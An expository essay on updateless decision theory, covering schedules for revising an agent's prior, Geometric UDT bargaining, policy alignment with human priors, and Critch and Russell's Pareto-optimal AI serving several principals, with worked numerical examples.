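| Date of the standpoint in week *t* | Payments on a toss seen in week 10 | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| *t* (ordinary updating) | 0 | $0 |
| *t* − 5 | 5 | $2,250 |
| *t*/2 | 10 | $4,500 |
| √*t* | 90 | $40,500 |
| 0 (never updating) | No end | No limit |

All but the last of these schedules, including ordinary updating, satisfy Eventual Learning, so the condition doesn't determine how fast the agent should learn. Demski wants a schedule slow enough that the agent learns to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each week. Any lag long enough to leave out the latest toss achieves this, and the agent can still learn from earlier weeks that Omega is honest. It can also learn to ignore Lizard World. If it is sure by week 10 that it lives on Earth, it stops obeying the lizards in week 20 under *f*(*t*) = *t*/2.

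A lag has drawbacks too. Omega could show the agent the coin in week 10 and not ask for money until week 20, when the agent would refuse. With *f*(*t*) = *t*/2, corrections also take longer as the agent ages. If it discovers a mistake after ten years, it acts on the mistaken standpoint for another ten.

Demski uses the Eventual Learning condition mainly to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

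### Restricting the prior instead

Demski's other condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility under P*n*. This includes P0, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior and all the updated ones at once.

An agent can easily satisfy every P*n* when branches don't interact, because the same action is then best under all of them. In the repeated mugging this is impossible, since paying forever is best under P0 and refusing is best under P10. An updateless agent can avoid such conflicts if its prior rules out branches that affect each other forever. For example, an agent whose prior ruled out any coin toss mattering for more than a year would pay Omega for a year and then stop, without updating on the toss.

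The imagined critic in Demski's essay objects that this is advising people to be delusional, unless reality also limits how long branches can interact. Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid a repeated mugging, but offers two partial defenses. First, theories of learning often assume the world contains no traps, meaning irreversible disasters, because an agent that might meet one can't safely explore. A limit on interaction between branches could be a similar simplification. Second, an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such interactions at a time, so it may have a limit anyway.

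The first defense is a good reason to study agents with such priors, but a weaker reason to build them. It is also an open question whether a prior can be broad enough for the agent to learn about muggings and still satisfy Learning-UDT. One reviewer of the essay thought that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless.

### Revising the prior only for new ideas

Under the proposal by Macé and colleagues, ordinary evidence never changes the prior. The agent revises its prior only when it thinks of a possibility the prior left out or finds better principles for setting priors. Conditioning can't make these revisions, because it only rescales weights the agent has already assigned. Instead, the agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy still available under that prior.

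Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she keeps going and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver keeps going, and −10 if they crash. She has thought only of normal drivers, who swerve if they predict that she will keep going whatever they do, so she commits to keep going and expects to get 0. But the other driver doesn't swerve, and it occurs to her that some drivers never do.

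Let *c* be the prior probability Alice should have given to these reckless drivers. Never swerving was worth −10*c*, and swerving when the other driver keeps going was worth −1, so she should now swerve if *c* is above 0.1. An updating agent would swerve whatever *c* was, because it can see the car coming. If Alice decides that *c* should have been 0.05, she keeps going and crashes.

In the repeated mugging, the agent always knew that the coin might land heads, so seeing heads gives it no new idea and it keeps paying. The agent's prior also already includes Lizard World, so only better principles for setting priors could reduce the weight it gives that world. Macé and colleagues leave open what those principles are and aren't sure that suitable ones exist for uncertainty about logic.

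One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between old possibilities the same when a new one appears. If an agent gave heads and tails 0.5 each and now gives 0.02 to the coin landing on its edge, heads and tails get 0.49 each. The rule doesn't determine how much weight the edge should get. Critics also point out that a new idea can change the ratio between old possibilities. Someone who first hears of two-headed coins, for example, has a reason to raise heads relative to tails.

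Other agents can exploit this open-mindedness. If a normal driver knows that Alice would swerve once she thought of reckless drivers, that driver can keep going just to give her the idea. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores new ideas whenever acting on them would make it exploitable. But if *c* should have been 0.5, ignoring the idea has an expected payoff of −5 under Alice's revised prior, compared with −1 for swerving. They prefer the exploitable agent, and show that in some problems no policy is both unexploitable and best under the revised prior.

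Kokotajlo objected to the proposal, arguing that agents would race to behave outrageously to change one another's priors. Its proposers answered that Alice would have wanted to swerve anyway if she had known about reckless drivers from the start. Kokotajlo replied that someone who gives in to threats could say the same.

How serious this is depends on how Alice sets *c*. The other driver's stunt can make her think of reckless drivers, but under the proposal it shouldn't count as evidence that they are common. The stunt will work if she simply gives every new type of driver the same weight as the old one, but not if she concludes that *c* should have been 0.05.

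### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain. In a simple version from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times because of the same toss. The agent compares policies by multiplying its final wealth in the two branches instead of averaging it. With a prize of $1,000 for each payment, the results are:

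| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $1,500 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $2,500 | 750,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $3,500 | 700,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $4,500 | 450,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $5,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, and it also pays twice with Demski's prize of $10,000. An agent that weighted the branches equally would pay all five times.

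If Omega accepted part payments, the agent would do best to pay $225 in total, leaving $275 after heads and $2,750 after tails. At that point, an extra dollar after heads raises the product ten times as much as an extra dollar after tails. The agent therefore stops where an ordinary updateless agent with a prior of 10/11 for heads would be indifferent about paying. Bargaining in effect changes the prior by an amount that depends on the stakes.

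This version assumes that both branches end up with nothing if they fail to agree. If the agent would instead refuse Omega and keep its $500, which seems a more natural assumption, the heads branch could only lose by bargaining, so there would be no deal. Demski admits that the analysis is hand-wavy.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. The fallback is whatever an updating agent would do. Let V*i*(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis *i* is true. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

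Π [V*i*(π) − V*i*(fallback)], multiplying over all hypotheses *i*.

In Demski's example, an AI system doesn't know whether people value rainbows or puppies. It considers both equally likely and will find out within seconds of starting. If the values under each hypothesis concern only worlds where that hypothesis is true, an updateless system makes whatever people turn out to value. The problem is hypotheses that Diffractor calls nosy neighbors, whose values also concern worlds where the hypothesis is false. For example, someone who values puppies might want them to exist in other possible worlds too.

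Suppose both hypotheses are nosy, and the system can make either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90 in each world. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making what people value has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. The updateless system therefore makes rainbows even when it is certain that people value puppies. Geometric UDT forbids this, because utility under the puppy hypothesis would be 0 instead of the 90 that an updating system achieves.

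The rule still allows the hypotheses to trade. Suppose that rainbows are worth 150 in the world where people value puppies, and puppies are worth 95 in the world where people value rainbows. If the system makes only one thing in each world, it has four policies:

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 |
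| Always make rainbows | 250 | 0 | 125 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 185 | 92.5 |
| Make the opposite of what people value | 150 | 95 | 122.5 |

With a prior of 0.5 for the rainbow hypothesis, an ordinary updateless system always makes rainbows. A system using Geometric UDT makes the opposite of what people value, because no other policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses. An ordinary updateless system would do the same if its prior for the rainbow hypothesis were between 0.375 and about 0.487. Demski calls a prior in this range fair, in contrast to the honest prior of 0.5.

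Here the fair prior lowers average value by 2.5 units but guarantees that neither hypothesis does worse than it would under updating. One reader of the post asked why the system in the original example shouldn't just make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make and both hypotheses care equally about every world. Demski agreed that it should if the 50-50 prior fully describes what people want. But if people have true values that they can't yet state, Demski thinks the guarantee is worth having, because it protects those values whatever they are.

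The rule works badly when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite values. One can gain only if the other loses, so if neither loses, both gains are zero. The product is then zero even for a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis. A very broad prior may contain an opposite for every hypothesis, and then no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition that almost certainly includes the true values. Another reader noticed that the formula needs an explicit ban on losses, because two negative gains have a positive product.

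The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. Demski believes that the rule can handle uncertainty about the correct prior as well as about values. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the agent won't burn $100 on Earth for the lizards, because that would leave Earth worse off than updating would. But if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent won't pay Omega either. It pays only if both results belong to one hypothesis, such as "Omega tosses a fair coin", under which the deal is worth $450. The agent's designer still has to decide which kinds of uncertainty the agent should be updateless about.

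### Will the agent want to keep revising?

Soto doubts that any general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. For example, if an agent updates only on which prior it really endorses, another agent could predict that change and exploit it like any other. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting agent behaves reasonably when the assumption is wrong. Demski also argues that paying Omega only some of the time gets part of the benefit of both learning and commitment. Soto replies that the agent still has to choose between the two in each particular case.

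Demski sees no conflict between these positions. In the repeated mugging, a schedule like *f*(*t*) = *t*/2 gets some of the strategic gains and limits the losses. But the agent can't use it to determine whether it should make the next payment, and someone still has to choose the schedule.

The agent may also want to override its schedule. In week 19 it can foresee that it will stop paying Omega the following week. From its current standpoint, which predates the toss, each further payment is still worth $450, so it wants to bind itself to keep paying. The critic in the 2024 essay raises this problem, and Demski answers that nobody has proved that fully updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either.

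Demski and colleagues partly filled this gap in 2025 with theorems on self-modification. All the theorems assume that only the agent's behavior matters, which excludes cases like Finnveden's Alice, whose choice of successor correlates with different things than the successor's action does. The most realistic theorem for agents that choose one action at a time also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.

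These theorems don't help an agent whose prior changes, because they assume that it evaluates all its decisions with the same prior. For agents that learn, Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will have to restrict self-modification, because an agent can't find out in finite time whether a permanent change was good. Freezing a prior forever is one such change.

Demski and colleagues are also exploring a way to keep the prior and still use later beliefs. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that puts extra constraints on statements too large for the inductor to have assigned probabilities to yet. Changes in the inductor's beliefs then count as ordinary Bayesian updates, so in principle an updateless agent could plan how to respond to them. Demski and colleagues say this solves the problem of size, but not all the other problems of uncertainty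 about computation.

### The price of an occasional change

Economists and statisticians have a related worry about people who replace their models. Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair and then sees 100 heads in a row. Bayes' rule still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. A prior that covers every possible bias would solve this problem, but under that prior, a long sequence of alternating heads and tails would count as evidence of a fair coin. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, asks what people lose when they adopt a new model in such cases instead of trying to include every pattern in their prior.

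The usual objection is that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they will accept but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair but will raise its credence in heads to 90% if the first five tosses are all heads, which has a probability of 1/32. A bookmaker can offer it three bets:

- Before the first toss, the agent accepts a bet that applies only if all five tosses land heads. It wins $50 if the sixth toss is tails and loses $50 if it is heads.
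- After five heads, the agent accepts a bet that wins $10 if the sixth toss is heads and loses $90 if it is tails. Together with the first bet, this loses $40 either way.
- Before the first toss, the agent also accepts a bet that wins $38.75 if there are five heads and loses $1.25 otherwise.

Each bet seems fair to the agent when it accepts, but the agent always loses $1.25 overall. Weinstein proves that the sure loss is at most the probability the agent initially gave to changing its model times the most it could lose on bets made after the change. Here the limit is $90/32, or about $2.81. If the agent initially gives a 5% chance to changing its model and never risks more than $100 after a change, its sure loss is at most $5.

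The 5% has to cover every possible change of model. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely unlikely, so an agent that took this as a reason to change its model would change it whatever sequence came up. Weinstein's solution is for the agent to plan its changes in advance. After a few alternating tosses, for example, it might decide to abandon its model if the next six tosses continue the pattern. Under the fair-coin model, that has a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%, which leaves the agent about 3.4% for other plans.

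This result gives some support to open-minded revision, which also replaces the prior without following Bayes' rule. It is less relevant to Eventual Learning. When branches don't interact, an agent with a lagging standpoint already acts on the same probabilities as an updating agent, so it isn't open to a Dutch book. Its problems arise with predictors like Omega, which respond to what the agent would do, whereas Weinstein's bets depend only on events.

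Predictors are a problem for open-minded agents too. The sure loss in the example is small only because the agent wins the third bet when the five heads appear. Without that bet, it would lose $40 whenever it changed its model, and someone who could make the coin land heads five times could collect $40 every time. The driver who keeps going to make Alice think of reckless drivers similarly controls when she changes her prior.

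## Whose beliefs should an AI system use as its prior?

An agent that revises its prior still has to start with one, and the people who build an AI system can choose that prior. They could leave the system with whatever beliefs it has early on, give it their own beliefs, have it estimate what people in general believe, or combine the beliefs of many people. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses a thought experiment to show that getting the system's values right doesn't settle this choice. If we had discovered the correct human utility function and knew how to build an updateless system that would pursue it, we would still have to decide which prior to give the system.

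Demski's imagined critic answers that an AI system's prior should be exactly our own. A system with a much broader prior, such as a universal prior, would sacrifice things we value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in. If its prior already contained too much knowledge, the system would turn down bargains we would want it to make.

The system's own early beliefs could have both faults, since it might start with a large database of theorems and hardly any idea which world it is in. Macé and colleagues add that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary or rest on principles that the agent would reject after more thought.

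The designers' beliefs are probably more sensible, and the designers would at least approve of the bargains the system made. But other people will have to live with those bargains too, and they may have different beliefs. There is also a practical obstacle. Demski's thought experiment assumes that we have the human utility function but that nobody can write down the human prior.

### Acting on people's beliefs

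Demski had argued for using human beliefs in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Many proposals for safe AI involve value learning, in which a system works out what people want and then pursues it using its own beliefs about what will happen. Demski's alternative, policy alignment, uses people's beliefs as well as their values. For simplicity, suppose the system serves one perfectly rational person. When it is in a state of knowledge *e*, it should take the action *a* that maximizes

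E_H[U_H | the system does *a* when its state of knowledge is *e*].

Here U_H is the person's utility function, and E_H is an average weighted by the person's probabilities. This system judges its actions from the standpoint of the person it serves, while an updateless agent uses that of its earlier self.

The two approaches can recommend different actions even when no branches interact. Suppose a plan would raise people's utility by 100 if it works and lower it by 100 if it fails, and there is no time to test it. The system thinks the plan has a 90% chance of working, so it expects a gain of 80. People think the plan has a 20% chance, so they expect a loss of 60. A value learner carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned system doesn't, because the people it serves wouldn't want it to.

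People also have beliefs about how reliable the system is. Suppose they think it endorses 90% of the plans that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. Its endorsement should then raise their probability that the plan would work from 0.2 to about 0.69, and given their own beliefs, they should want the system to go ahead. If they instead think it endorses 30% of the plans that wouldn't work, their probability rises only to about 0.43, and the system should hold back.

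One reader of the post objected that if a system knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how, it should still buy the ticket. Demski replied that this depends on whether the person thinks the system is well calibrated about lotteries. Buying the ticket would rarely require much trust. If it costs $2 and wins $1 million, the person should favor buying as long as they think the system has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. A plan that could do great harm requires far more trust, so the objection is much weaker there.

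The choice of beliefs also matters when somebody predicts the system. Suppose the system starts with a million digits of pi in memory, and the person it serves knows only a hundred. If Omega bases a logical mugging on a digit that only the system knows, the system will refuse to pay if it uses its own beliefs, although the person would want it to pay. The same reader thought that a system that knows the digit is right not to pay. Demski answered with a case that doesn't depend on accepting muggings. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the system will take half the contents, and $10 if it predicts that the system will take everything. The system's prior includes a proof of how much is in the box. Given that proof, taking everything is always better, so the system does that and gets $10. A person without the proof would have wanted it to take half and get $500.

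Another argument for policy alignment is that people's choices may not reveal their probabilities and utilities separately. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed that one can change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its decisions. Demski imagines an agent that seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It may consider a world without love extremely unlikely, or it may not care what happens in such a world, and it behaves the same either way.

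Combining one agent's utilities with another's probabilities is risky. Suppose a person's choices fit two readings equally well: a probability of 0.01 for some world and a stake of 100 in what happens there, or a probability of 0.1 and a stake of 10. The product of probability and stake is 1 on both readings. If a value learner replaces the person's probability with its own, say 0.5, the product becomes 50 on the first reading and 5 on the second. A policy-aligned system uses only the product, so it doesn't have to choose between the two readings.

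### Are human beliefs good enough?

One worry about policy alignment is that people are often wrong. Demski replies that a system with a human prior would still act on what it learned in most situations, as updateless agents generally do. It can use the output of an algorithm that the person trusts more than their own judgment, and it can search for plans the person would never have thought of. The system needs its own beliefs only to estimate the person's probabilities and utilities, so a large disagreement with the person about a plan's consequences should do less damage.

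Human beliefs are also probably inconsistent, and the system has to decide which of them to treat as mistakes. People may not understand some of its evidence, and then they have no opinion about how it should respond. Demski suggests describing the system's policies in a compact form that people can judge, but admits that they might misunderstand even a short program.

Commenting on the post, Dai raised a more basic doubt about whether an AI system should adopt any of his probabilities uncritically, since he would happily change many of them if someone solved the right philosophical problems. Dai thought the answer depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, the system should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps it should learn that person's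 probabilities.

Demski replied that a system using Dai's prior would allow for the chance that good arguments would persuade Dai, and might spend a lot of effort looking for such arguments. But Demski accepted policy alignment only to the extent of accepting updateless decision theory, and didn't know whether any fixed state of belief was worth locking in. By 2024, Demski no longer thought the aim should be to find "our" prior. People are still working out which beliefs they endorse, so Demski prefers to speak of looking for the correct prior.

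Another commenter preferred a practical compromise in which the system would act on its own beliefs about what serves human values, but ask people whenever its choice differed too much from what they would approve of. This would work well for the risky plan if there were time to ask. It wouldn't help much with Omega, because an informed answer would be based on facts that the system's policy is supposed to ignore.

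### Could the system learn which prior is ours?

If nobody can write down the human prior, the system could start out unsure about it and study people to learn it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a system that has narrowed the possibilities down to two, P1 and P2. P1 is the human prior, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by P1's standards. The system is clever enough to discover which one is the human prior. The critic in the dialogue, who has defended updatelessness throughout, agrees that the system should update on this discovery.

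A reader questioned whether an updateless system would need to change its prior. For example, the system might face two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other causing a loss of $10,000 if opened, and a long calculation that reveals which is which. If it has time, it does the calculation and opens the envelope with the $100. Otherwise it leaves both closed. It doesn't have to change its prior in either case.

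Demski answered with the example of rainbows and puppies, which also appears in *Geometric UDT*. The reader is right if each set of values concerns only the world where people hold it, but not if each set counts both worlds equally. With even odds, and with rainbows worth 100 and puppies 90 in each world, the four policies have these expected utilities:

| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
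|---|---|---|
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what people value | 0 | 95 |

So the updateless system does what a value learner should do in the first case, but ignores what it learns in the second.

Learning can fail even if values don't concern both worlds equally. Let *n* be the weight that each set of values gives the other world compared with its own. With even odds, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + *n*), which is more than the 95 from matching if *n* is above 0.9. That threshold is high, but it depends on the odds. If the system starts out 90% confident that people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 90 × (1 + *n*) and matching is worth 99, so any *n* above 0.1 is enough.

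People may have such values. Demski points out that someone can care about patterns in Conway's Game of Life in the abstract, not only in games that somebody runs. Mathematics contains descriptions of many other worlds, so a person who cares about mathematical structures may also care about what happens in those worlds. Ordinary values can have the same effect if Omega simulates the rainbow world from inside the puppy world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what it sees.

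Moral values seem more likely than tastes to apply across worlds. Someone who likes vanilla ice cream doesn't want to impose it on a version of themselves who prefers chocolate, but someone who thinks torture is wrong probably wouldn't want it to happen even in a world where people had come to approve of it. Assigning zero probability to values that apply across worlds would therefore be rash, and Demski rejects that solution.

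One reader of *Geometric UDT* suggested telling the system to match its output to the values it observes around it, instead of satisfying an uncertain set of values everywhere. Another thought people would rather have a system follow a good process for finding out their true values than gamble on what they are. Either change would fix the example, in effect by making the system update about values while it stays updateless about other things. Designers would then have to separate uncertainty about values from uncertainty about the world, which is difficult if the two can't be told apart from people's choices.

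The problem also affects learning a prior. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski compares hypotheses about values that concern other worlds to Lizard World, where what happens depends on what the agent does on Earth. If P2 gives a lot of weight to such worlds, P2 can influence the system even after the system learns that our prior is P1.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a method Christiano proposed for learning human priors. The method aims to produce the answers people would give if they had learned from all the data an AI system has seen. People judge how plausible various background assumptions are and what follows from them, while machine learning searches for plausible assumptions that fit the data. The post describes this as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Even if it worked, it would mainly produce the beliefs people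 should have after seeing the data, whereas an updateless system would also need the beliefs they should have had before seeing it.

### Serving people who disagree

So far the system has served one person, or people who share a prior. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what a system should do for several people (its "principals") who differ in both beliefs and values. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, under which nobody can be made better off, by their own beliefs and values, without making somebody else worse off.

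The economist John Harsanyi had studied the case where everyone has the same beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and the weights never change. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change if beliefs differ. After observing *o*, the system should choose the action *a* that maximizes

Σ *w*ⱼ · Pⱼ(*o*) · Eⱼ[Uⱼ | *o*, *a*], summing over all principals *j*.

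Here *w*ⱼ is principal *j*'s starting weight, Pⱼ(*o*) is the probability *j*'s prior gave to the system's observations, and the last factor is the utility *j* would now expect from the action. The system evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to those whose priors better predicted its observations.

Suppose A gives rain a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.3, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If it stays dry, the rescaled weights are 0.125 for A and 0.875 for B. If both treat each day as independent and it rains five days in a row, A ends up with more than 99% of the weight.

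Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to explain why people might agree to this. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or split it evenly. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what color it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

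No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both of them. Regardless of the cake's color, such a robot gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and Bob the whole cake only if hers is at most 1/3. A robot with shifting weights starts with a weight of 0.5 for each person. When it sees a red cake, it raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and gives her the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had been only 60% sure, her weight would have risen to 0.6, and the robot would have split the cake. They would have wanted that too, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

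The proof treats the principals' beliefs as parts of a single prior, as if a weighted coin decided whether the robot lives in the world Alice describes or the one Bob describes. The robot updates in the usual way on which world it is in. Each person's utility counts only in the world that person describes, which avoids the trouble with rainbows and puppies.

To the principals, however, the policy resembles an updateless one. When the cake turns out green, Alice gets nothing and would now prefer a split. She accepted the policy only because of what she would have received if the cake had been red, much like the two powers that agree to share resources before they know which will win. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people still honor them once the bets are settled. Their model also leaves out predictors like Omega. With such predictors, one could still evaluate a whole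 policy by adding up its expected value under each principal's prior, but the weights would no longer be enough to choose each action separately.

They study the problem mainly because countries might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. A shared system is more attractive if each side expects to do well from it. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a later version of the result. Critch told Filan (2020), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that the result is not a recommendation and is "simultaneously a negative result". A system that follows the rule settles a small bet between its principals at every step, so principals with inaccurate beliefs keep losing influence.

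The loss extends beyond the subject they were wrong about. In the rain example, B would have less say over health care or education because of a bad weather forecast. Critch sees a conflict between cooperation and fairness, because the prospect of winning these bets helps persuade people to join, but the bets then leave some of them much worse off. Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards better predictions and has been fairly stable. Critch replied that people have protested against it, partly because it concentrates wealth among those who can afford to predict well.

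### Agreement for opposite reasons

It is also doubtful whether the robot should follow a preference just because Alice and Bob share it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement carries no weight when people agree for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. *Philippe Mongin*, an article in his memory, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

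Alice and Bob's bet has the same structure. Suppose they both assigned red the same probability, *q*. Alice would expect 30 × *q* from the bet and Bob 30 × (1 − *q*). These add up to 30, so at least one of them would expect 15 or less and would prefer the 20 from an even split. They both prefer the bet only because they disagree about how likely red is. Under any single probability for red, the bet lowers their combined utility from 40 to 30.

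Mongin connects this to an impossibility theorem. Suppose an observer has one prior and one utility function, and must share every unanimous preference. If people's beliefs and values differ in certain ways, the observer has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and under a stricter version of the requirement no such observer can exist. Critch and Russell's robot avoids the theorem because how much it values giving Alice cake depends on the cake's color, which Mongin's framework does not allow. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar impossibility results to spurious unanimity, but also proves that a related principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors.

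One response is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities and utilities. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility, but he doesn't think it is enough, because even a shared probability can be misleading. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling anyone its color. An observer asks each how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person also drew one. Someone who drew a black ball answers 0.9.

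If both people answer 0.1, averaging their probabilities gives 0.1. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The average is wrong because each person's answer reflects evidence that the other doesn't have. An AI system that averaged people's current beliefs could make the same mistake. It would do better to find out what evidence people have and combine their priors separately. An updateless system has to do this anyway, because people's current beliefs may already reflect the result of Omega's toss.

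Critch would also like people to share information before they hand control to a common system, so that fewer of them sign up because of a mistake. This would help both people at the urn, who would agree once they shared what they knew. It wouldn't remove every disagreement if, as Critch thinks, people's genes and cultures give them different priors. They would still have to negotiate their starting weights, which Critch and Russell's theorem leaves open.
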